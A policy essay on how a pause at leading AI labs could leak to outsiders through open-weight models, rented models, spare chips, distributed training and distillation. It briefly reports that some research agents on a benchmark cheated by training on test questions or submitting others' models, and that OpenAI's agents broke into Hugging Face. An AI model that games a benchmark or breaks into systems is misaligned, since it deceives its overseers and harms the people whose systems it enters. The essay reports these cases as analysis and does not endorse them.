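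The evidence therefore suggests that open-weight models lag released closed models by four to ten months, probably closer to ten for research. The most recent figure on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October, is six to seven months for hacking skills. If the four-to-ten-month lag still held in December 2026, the best open-weight models would be about as good as closed models released between February and August. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic began in October 2025, so outsiders may already be able to download assistants comparable to some that contributed to it.

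### Models that do AI research

Experiments on automated AI research involve at least two models, one that does the research and one that it tries to improve. The model being improved is nearly always open-weight, so outsiders could certainly obtain it during a pause. The model doing the research is often a closed model from a leading lab, so what outsiders could do depends more on whether they have access to a model that can fill that role.

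The best direct evidence comes from Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*. They gave each research agent a small language model that had received no post-training, a single H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent had to raise the small model's score on one benchmark. It received no starter code, training data or advice, so it had to find or generate examples, write the training program, fix whatever broke and decide what to try next. The team used four small models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice, which made 28 combinations for each agent. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

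| Model that did the research | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 17.1 |
| GLM 5 | Open | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 7.2 |
| None (small models before training) | | 7.5 |
| None (the developers' own post-trained versions) | | 51.1 |

The best open-weight agent, GLM 5, raised the small models' average by 6.4 points. That is about 40% of the 15.7-point gain from the best closed agent, Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month. Kimi K2 Thinking produced no improvement, although it was only a few months older than Kimi K2.5 and did well on other benchmarks.

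The untrained small models averaged 18.1 when shown a few worked examples with each question, which is higher than any open-weight agent scored. The comparison with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may be a little unfair to the open-weight agents, which ran once each on a general-purpose program for controlling agents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models mostly ran on their makers' own programs. The choice of program made little difference to Opus 4.5, but one OpenAI model scored about 20 on its maker's program and 7.7 on the general one.

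Agents could beat the professionals when the goal was narrow enough. One of OpenAI's models trained Google's small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had built its version for general use, and the agent had optimised for that single test. Some agents cheated, in ways such as training on the test questions or submitting a finished model made by someone else. The benchmark had a judge to catch them, and an outside firm would need one too if it left its agents unsupervised.

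Scores rose quickly after March. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in issue 468 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 on PostTrainBench by itself and 44.7 when Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, organised its work. He says the benchmark's creators verified the Locus results. An outside company therefore got about ten more points from a rented model by writing better software around it. The result doesn't show that open-weight models can do the same research, because Opus 5 is closed.

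Intology also built a variant of the benchmark with much more computing power, and this one includes an open-weight researcher, GLM-5.2. With more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, Locus scored 51.6, above the official version of the small model it was improving. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 42.7. The gap between closed and open models had almost disappeared, perhaps because extra attempts make up for weaker judgement when a model can measure each result. Intology designed this variant and has an interest in the outcome, so the numbers need independent confirmation. If they are right, they matter a good deal for leakage, because the thousand-chip firm from the earlier example could supply 4,000 chip-hours in four hours for about $8,000.

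All of this evidence concerns small models. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. The system proposed changes to the data and training method, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, a process that normally takes people weeks. It improved Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model, but this is not evidence that an open-weight model could have done the research.

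Open-weight models have also made discoveries on problems where a computer can score each attempt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and kept training it on a single problem while it searched for a solution. The model wrote programs for AI chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier programs, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Faster chip programs make later AI research cheaper, so a model that anyone can download carried out a small part of the acceleration loop.

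Chinese developers claim to have gone further. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model handled 30 to 50% of a reinforcement learning research workflow and had helped to improve itself. MiniMax was announcing a product, so it had reason to give a high estimate, and the figure, like Anthropic's code figures, doesn't measure progress. Still, an American pause wouldn't cover MiniMax, which says it is already doing what the pause would stop at Anthropic or OpenAI.

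Open-ended research is much harder to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly. But Opus 4.8 also scored 44.3 on Intology's variant of PostTrainBench, so a good score on that benchmark evidently does not make a model a competent independent researcher.

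PostTrainBench supplies a goal and a number to maximise, whereas writing a research paper requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether the result means anything. Outsiders with good researchers can make those decisions themselves and leave the engineering to a model, and open-weight models are already useful for this. A group without such researchers would gain much less from the models, so the researchers who leave a paused lab matter more to leakage than the models outsiders download.

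### The hardware for Kimi K3

An open-weight model is free to download, but the largest ones need expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers can store each of these numbers in 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of precision, so the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

All of the model's weights have to be in the chips' memory for it to run at a reasonable speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of tasks running at once. A research agent that works for hours on a large body of code needs a lot of this additional memory.

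Companies usually buy or rent these chips in servers of eight. Three servers would hold the model and leave about half a terabyte free. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. Nvidia's newer B300 chips have 288 gigabytes each, so one server would be enough. The thousand-chip firm could run about 40 copies of Kimi K3 on its H100s, with each copy working on several tasks at once. It would then have no chips left for the experiments that the agents proposed.

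A university department or a start-up could afford one copy, but few hobbyists could. They would probably choose a smaller model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 370 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a single H100 server. Even smaller models run on a gaming computer. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that these matched the performance of the best closed models within a year.

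Altering a large model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores each parameter at higher precision along with several other numbers it uses to calculate the next adjustment. For Kimi K3, that comes to 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s, not counting working space. Smaller groups can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, a method known as LoRA.

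Even this takes skill with a very large model. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt to train GLM-5.2 in this way to play a level of *Super Mario Bros.* The company's engineers had to fix a series of faults, the first of which was that even the compressed model did not fit into the available memory. Outsiders with experience of large training runs would therefore have a considerable advantage in improving such models over others with the same access to the weights.

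### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that rents out a model keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can monitor how customers use the model, ban some of them, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies on machines it cannot see or control. AISI points out that the company then loses these options permanently, and that users can often train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

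A government could order websites to remove an open-weight model's files and cloud companies to stop hosting it. That would inconvenience new users, and it would matter most for models like Kimi K3 that few people can run on their own hardware. It would not affect anyone who already had a copy and the chips to run it. So a pause on the leading labs could not make outsiders' models worse than they were on the day it began.

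An outsider could get more out of a model like Kimi K3 for a while by building better software around it, as the ten points that Locus added to Opus 5 suggest, or by post-training it further. Both approaches probably have diminishing returns, so someone outside the paused labs would have to train successors to keep the acceleration loop going for long.

Several companies could do this. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that those for two other leading Chinese models from late 2025 took a little over 4 × 10^24 each. All three are below even the European threshold. At the rate calculated earlier, a thousand H100s could repeat the Kimi K2.5 run in about six months. This excludes failed runs, smaller experiments and assembling the data, which are large costs for anyone without Moonshot's experience.

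The best-placed developers do not seem to be short of money. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but the company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing their weights, which they could do, other outsiders would have to rent from them or train their own models. How good the successors to their current models would be depends partly on how much Chinese developers now learn from American models, for instance through distillation.

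### Renting models from the paused labs

Most of the proposed pauses would let the leading labs keep selling their existing models. An outsider could do AI research with a model several months ahead of any it could download, without buying or configuring chips. Intology already works this way, since Locus scored its 44.7 with a rented Claude model.

The AI Futures Project's full stop would bar a lab's own researchers from using Claude or GPT to design the next generation of models, but a start-up could still do so unless the law or the lab prevented it.

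Anthropic's commercial terms already bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models. Since September 2025 the company has also refused to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership, even if they operate outside China. The ban on competing uses would probably apply to a start-up that wanted to build its own general-purpose model, but probably not to a university group using Claude to test a new training method. The start-up could then read about the method in the group's paper.

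Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, proposed reversing such limits. In a thread that Willison (2026) reprinted in June, Howard said the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent one company from becoming too powerful. He accused Anthropic of choosing the opposite by using its best model for its own research and threatening, in his words, to "sabotage others who try".

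Howard would rather open AI research to as many people as possible than slow it, and he addressed his proposal to those who say it should slow down. The proposal is a weak way to slow research because, if outsiders used the top model well enough, one of them would overtake its developer and the frontier would move. The restriction would then pass to the new leader, and another company could overtake that one. Howard's argument about power is better. A lab that keeps its strongest model for its own research gains an advantage over everyone else, and a pause that let only outsiders use the model would reduce that advantage by increasing leakage.

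A government that cared more about leakage could forbid the covered labs from selling their models for AI research. This would be easier to enforce than any rule on open weights, because the labs can see what their customers do and can cut them off. But the labs would have trouble recognising the research, because code that trains a language model looks much like code that trains a fraud-detection system. Small projects would not stand out by their spending either. Rank and colleagues paid between $600 and $750 in model fees to put Opus 4.6 through all 28 of their combinations. Customers whom a lab turned away might also buy access through a reseller.

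The ban would also hamper research that depends on the strongest models. Safety researchers use them to study how AI systems behave, and PostTrainBench needed them to measure how far automated research had come. An exemption for safety research would require classifying projects, the same problem an exemption for universities would raise.

Determined outsiders would respond to the ban by switching to open-weight models. This would set their tools back by roughly four to ten months, the amount by which open-weight models lag, and the gap would shrink if the covered labs released nothing new. The ban could still be worthwhile in a short pause, but it would achieve little by itself in a pause of several years.

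### Whether to restrict open weights

Current American policy places few restrictions on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for hacking risks but does not yet cover open ones. A pause that took its list of models from this framework would also leave out open models.

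The article also describes a disagreement about whether open models make people safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. The AI-risk researcher Henry Papadatos says this is overstated because attackers change their methods much faster than organisations such as hospitals can change their defences. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

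An American restriction would also be less effective at limiting AI research because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Washington could stop American companies from publishing weights, and perhaps stop American cloud companies from hosting foreign ones, but it could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing theirs. A Chinese export control on the country's strongest models would do more to limit what American start-ups and universities could download, though it would come too late for Kimi K3 and would leave Chinese developers free to use those models at home.

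Some researchers think restrictions would mainly move people to places where nobody can supervise them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if governments limit access without offering an alternative, demand will shift to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not how many would do so to continue AI research, which is harder to hide than a chatbot conversation because it needs large amounts of computing power over long periods. Gomes expects less of this shift where governments subsidise access to monitored cloud services.

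Whether a restriction delays anyone depends on what else they could use. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this by assuming that each group finds a substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so the restriction would delay the defenders more.

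Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument, and he does not conclude that developers should publish everything. Publication also helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can undo it. In his simulations, each of the four release policies he compares performs best under some assumptions.

The model is about attack and defence, but its reasoning also applies to a pause. A Chinese developer that trains its own models already has a substitute, so American restrictions on open weights would barely delay it. A well-funded start-up could rent a model or train one within a year or so. A university group might go much longer without a comparable model. Restricting open weights would therefore do the most to stop the outsiders who contribute least to the acceleration loop, including many AI safety researchers. AISI's own research on how models behave requires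 access to the weights.

Developers could instead publish in stages. Clark describes an idea from Thinking Machines, the American start-up that released the open-weight model Inkling. A company would first rent a model out, then let customers train their own versions on its machines, and publish the weights only later. Before publishing the weights, it could still withdraw the model if something went wrong. Users would get the weights later, which in a pause would lengthen the lag for everyone who relied on the model.

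Staged release would also allow time for tests. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines and four outside organisations tested it for help with weapons, hacking and general misuse, and for behaviour that might lead to a loss of control. Clark's list includes no test of how well the model could do AI research. A government that wanted to limit leakage would need such a test. PostTrainBench would be a reasonable starting point, although someone would have to decide what score was too high. Official post-training scores 51 and rented models already score in the forties, so ordinary improvements would soon push models past any limit low enough to be useful.

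Gomes would build the controls into chips, which could record large training runs or block unapproved ones while leaving the weights free to circulate. Unlike rules on publication, these controls would reach people who already have a copy of Kimi K3. But many countries would have to agree on the design and trust whoever approved the runs, and the chips now in data centres, which lack the controls, would remain usable for years.

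## How much computing power lies outside the paused labs

Outsiders who want to improve on a downloaded model need chips for experiments as well as for training. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few American companies. A pause might leave those chips with the companies or put many of them on the rental market, depending on what the paused labs are allowed to do with chips they can't use for research.

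### Why research takes more than one training run

The legal thresholds mostly measure the computing power that goes into a single model, but experiments use more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies that can copy methods richer rivals have already proved, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

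As a hypothetical example, a developer might have 200 ideas for better training and test each on a small model, using 10^22 operations per test. Because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, it would then retest the best 20 using 10^23 operations each, and the best two using 10^24 each. Each round uses 2 × 10^24 operations, so all three use 6 × 10^24, slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5's final run. At the rate calculated earlier, a thousand H100s would need about six months for the experiments and almost six more for the final run. A lab with 100,000 of these chips could do both in four days if the work divided perfectly among them.

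Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, has increased the demand for computing power. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Much of this work involves running the model to produce attempts, so it uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does, as do research agents.

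A lab's total compute also includes the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. The split may be quite different now. Few companies publish this split, so most comparisons between companies or countries use total compute.

### Who holds the chips

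The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% and all other countries together 10%, and forecasts little change through 2027. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the American share at about 74%. Their agreement may be weak evidence, because both figures closely match a 2025 survey of some 500 AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

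These shares imply an American advantage of about five to one, but people usually quote a ratio of sixteen to one, which comes from the think tank IFP. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that ratio is between the top American labs and the Chinese labs, with the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad included. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, uses the same number to compare the two countries as a whole instead. Five to one and sixteen to one could both be right, since China's chips may be spread over more companies and uses.

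Other estimates vary widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a national ratio of ten to one in November 2025. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said American labs have ten to a hundred times the resources of Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but those are two of the smaller Chinese developers. Sixteen to one is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for labs, though it could be wrong by a factor of two.

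The ratio for research compute could be lower, because a developer with few customers can generally spare a larger share of its chips for research. To use invented percentages, if American labs used 60% of their chips for research and Chinese labs, with fewer customers, used 80%, a ratio of sixteen to one in total compute would become twelve to one in research compute.

IFP estimates from past trends that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself put American labs about 13 months ahead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each adds equally to the lead, each is worth a little over three months. A fivefold advantage would then be worth between seven and eight months, so the choice of ratio matters a good deal.

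A pause could reverse the American labs' advantage in compute for capability research. Under the compute floors that the AI Futures Project proposes, American labs would keep about 5% of their compute for making models more capable. If they have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, that 5% equals 0.8 times the Chinese total. The group assumes that the required safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, which raises the effective amount to 1.6 times the Chinese total. The Chinese labs also need compute to serve customers, so the two sides might end up with similar amounts for capability research.

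China has few ways to increase its share quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. However, 80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States makes about fifty times as much AI computing power as China, and it expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese firms rent most of their foreign capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2026 they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are usually meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

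China's stock is still large compared with what one training run needs. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), estimated that Huawei had obtained enough chip parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through a proxy company, to match about a million H100s. That many H100s in one place could in principle pass 10^26 operations in three or four days. Heim argues that export controls limit a country's whole AI industry more than they prevent any single run. Research takes many runs, so the shortage would limit Chinese research more than the quality of the best Chinese model suggests.

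A pause that named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would leave out Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop models. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Much of the three companies' hardware serves cloud customers or runs their other products, but they could reassign some of it within weeks. A pause that used the FRONTIER Act's spending tests would probably cover them, so the legal definition could affect how much computing power lies outside the pause more than anything that happens in China.

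New companies can get a fair amount of computing power if they have the money. At $2 per chip-hour, a billion dollars rents about 57,000 H100s for a year. Universities have far less. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the largest academic AI machines, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which many British research groups share. A group that had the whole machine for a month could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as the final training run of one leading Chinese model.

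| Holder | Approximate total compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All American owners | 75% of the world's total | 2025 |
| All Chinese owners | 15% of the world's total | 2025 |
| All other countries | 10% of the world's total | 2025 |
| Chinese labs, including chips rented abroad | One-sixteenth of the top American labs' | 2026 |
| Each American technology giant | More than all its Chinese competitors together | 2026 |
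| A start-up spending $1 billion | 57,000 H100s for a year | Calculated at $2 per chip-hour |
| Isambard-AI, shared by many groups | 5,448 chips | 2025 |

Small owners also have trouble using the best models. Three H100 servers can barely hold Kimi K3's weights, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model to users lists at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower. A department with a single server therefore lags by more than the usual four to ten months.

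### The chips a pause would free

Under the AI Futures Project's full stop, the leading labs would also use their research chips to serve outside customers, and would leave idle any they couldn't use that way.

Suppose the paused labs have the equivalent of a million H100s and use 600,000 for research and 400,000 to serve customers. The full stop would make all one million available to customers, two and a half times the old supply. The fall in price would depend on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the labs are the only sellers, the new price is 2.5^(−1/ε) times the old one. The price would fall by 60% if the elasticity were 1 and by 37% if it were 2.

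The real fall would probably be smaller. Other companies sell AI services too, so total supply would rise by less than two and a half times, and no lab would sell for long below the cost of its electricity. Demand also seems to exceed supply now. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. Customers might therefore buy much of the extra capacity at close to the current price.

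Most of those buyers would be businesses and individuals using AI for tasks such as software and office work. A few would be AI developers. If these developers bought 5% of the additional capacity, or 30,000 chips' worth, the leakage rate measured in compute alone would be 5%. But they would be buying a model's output and could not train anything on the chips. A start-up could run more research agents for the same money, but it would still need its own chips for the experiments the agents proposed. Cheap inference would therefore help a firm more if it already had spare hardware.

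The proposal has a gap, because the floor is a percentage of a lab's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A lab that gave up a lease would still devote 100% of its remaining compute to customers, and the cloud company could rent the chips to anyone, for training as well as inference. If start-ups took a fifth of the 600,000 research chips, the leakage rate in compute would be 20%. Those 120,000 chips could together perform more than 10^26 operations in a month, and would cost about $2.1 billion a year at the old price. Long leases would slow the transfer, though a lab might be allowed to sublet.

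A regulator could close this gap by setting the floor at a fixed amount, based on the compute each lab had when the pause was announced. The labs would then have to keep paying for the chips even if they could not find enough customers, and a smaller lab might not be able to afford it. The government could compensate them, which would cost about $860 million a month for 600,000 chips at the assumed price.

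Recent events in Asia are the nearest thing to a test of what happens to freed chips. In the autumn of 2026, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms. The region then had excess capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Amazon was short of capacity at the same time, so other customers evidently don't rent every freed chip at once, perhaps because of location or contract terms. An unpaused developer willing to rent in Malaysia could probably get a good price.

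### Pooling scattered machines

A thousand outsiders with a few servers each may have a lot of computing power in total. But to train one large model together, they would have to connect those servers over the internet, which is much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

In ordinary training, each machine processes part of the data, and after every step the machines combine their proposed adjustments to the model. A model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 144 gigabytes of adjustments per step. Sending them over a fast home or office connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes, while the step itself might take seconds. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares the accumulated change.

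Training a model on servers far apart works reasonably well at modest scale. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 14 servers at a time on three continents, and reported that they were busy 83 to 96% of the time. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. Its developers described it as the largest training run of this kind, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part.

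Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5's final run, and a thousand H100s in one building could do it in two weeks. Training across sites also loses more than the time spent waiting for the network. When sites train separately for longer, the model tends to learn less from the same data, and this generally gets worse with more sites.

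Memory is another limit. In the simplest version of the method, every site holds a complete copy of the model and the numbers needed to adjust it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 terabytes, almost twice the memory of an H100 server. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each site would need the roughly 560 H100s calculated earlier, so hobbyists could not contribute much with gaming computers. Developers can divide a model between sites, but then the sites must communicate far more often.

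Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across locations. Machines can generate attempts at a task independently and send back only the results, while a central cluster adjusts the model. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, this way in 2025. Since American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, slow connections may matter less than they did when most compute went into the first stage of training.

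Separate owners have another disadvantage that better networks would not remove. If a method needs a test of 5 × 10^24 operations, a firm with a thousand H100s would take five months to run it, while a lab with 100,000 would take a day and a half. A hundred such firms would have as many chips as the lab and could test a hundred ideas that need less compute in parallel, but rivals would duplicate one another's work and keep their failures secret. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), bring larger gains as training compute grows. A firm that only ran small tests might discard such an idea. Outside compute would therefore support less research than the same amount in a single lab, unless the owners published their results or merged.

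### When chips spread too widely to control

Governments that tolerate some leakage at first may later want to stop the outsiders too. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they could lose the ability, partly because of where the chips end up. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He considers an agreement under which countries ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.

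Most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could find it. Barnett expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene, and he thinks this number matters more than their share of the world's total. Even if inspectors track 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% may be enough for a dangerous training run. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no formal records. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors from rival countries. Barnett thinks that the widespread proliferation of chips may be irreversible.

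Better algorithms make any untracked chips more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a thousand chips could do three years from now what takes 27,000 today. At a factor of 10, they could do what takes a million today. A pause on the leading labs should slow this progress, but research outside them would continue it.

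Running a model requires much less hardware than training it. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Once somebody has trained a model that can automate AI research, a government would therefore have to monitor very small clusters to prevent its use. For this reason, Barnett thinks preventing the training of such a model is much easier than containing it afterwards.

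Barnett's argument depends on a strict standard, that governments should be nearly certain nobody is training a dangerous model. He accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to take more risk, and a government that only wanted to slow the acceleration loop could tolerate some hidden clusters. His argument still gives a reason to care what happens to the paused labs' hardware, because a later and wider pause would be harder to enforce if the labs had sold their chips to hundreds of small buyers. If they kept the chips in the same data centres and used them to serve customers, officials would still know where to find them.

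### Controls on cloud companies and chip sales

Governments could conveniently apply controls through cloud companies, which have records of who rents their chips. A government that required the customer checks described earlier could also order cloud companies to refuse large orders from AI developers during a pause. The new American limits on renting to Chinese firms may already be having an effect. Zhipu has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware cites. But Zhipu is only one company, and weaker access to American models could also have contributed to the delays.

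Identity checks would not cover developers who own their hardware, and they would work poorly against a customer who split an order among several providers under different names. To find such customers, the providers would have to share their records with an official body. Cloud companies in countries that did not cooperate could offer the same chips without the checks.

Providers could also monitor what customers do with the chips. This would work best for ordinary large training runs, which keep many chips in constant communication for weeks. It would work less well for small experiments and for reinforcement learning, whose many separate attempts resemble normal use of a model. Watching for large data transfers would miss data carried in by hand. 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 rented servers, carrying their training data in suitcases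 that each held 15 hard drives. Training spread across many sites is harder to hide this way because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the pattern of these exchanges, though he acknowledges that competent adversaries might disguise it.

A rule that applied only to the labs' freed chips would be easy to get round. If a bank moved its computing to a paused lab's old data centre, the chips it had used before would become available to a start-up. Nobody would be using the freed chips for AI research, but the total available for AI research would still rise. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict AI developers' use of every large data centre or leave the freed chips idle. Leaving them idle would waste expensive equipment during a shortage.

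Controls on chip sales avoid some of these problems, since people can't use chips they never get. Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips when the United States threatened to restrict shipments there. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*. A study cited by Anthropic estimates that if the United States strengthened its restrictions, it would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

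Sales controls cannot restrict the chips China already has or the ones Huawei makes. When a limit is based on performance, buyers purchase large numbers of whatever falls just below it, as they have with graphics cards. Export controls also don't restrict purchases by unpaused American companies. Limiting those would require a licence for domestic purchases, perhaps for anyone who wanted more than a thousand advanced chips. Nvidia and its customers would fight such a rule, and hospitals, carmakers and weather services would need permission to buy hardware for work unrelated to the acceleration loop.

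Governments could start more cheaply with a register of new chips. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. He also mentions limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. A limit of ten terabytes, for example, would let a university run Kimi K3 on several servers but not train the whole model in the ordinary way, which takes about 45 terabytes. The university could still train a small set of parameters added to the model, or run thousands of experiments on smaller models.

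## What trailing developers lose when the leaders stop

Chinese labs have perhaps a sixteenth of the top American labs' computing power, yet their best models trail by only months. Many people in Washington conclude that the United States must keep going. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that every month counts.

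Some facts support the objection. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down*, Hajdari (2026) saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down, and cited a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Beijing can slow its companies, however. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American pause because it also wants AI development to be safe, but a government planning a pause could hardly count on that.

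Even if Beijing did nothing, China would overtake quickly only if its labs could progress as fast without a leader ahead of them as they do now. That depends on how much they gain from fast-following, or benefiting from a leader's progress by any route. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

### Training on a leader's answers

The best-documented route is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the stronger model can help at several stages of training. It can write new training material, show its reasoning step by step for the weaker model to imitate, or remove errors from an existing dataset. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts during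 reinforcement learning, which is valuable when the task is hard to check, such as converting a large program to another programming language without breaking anything.

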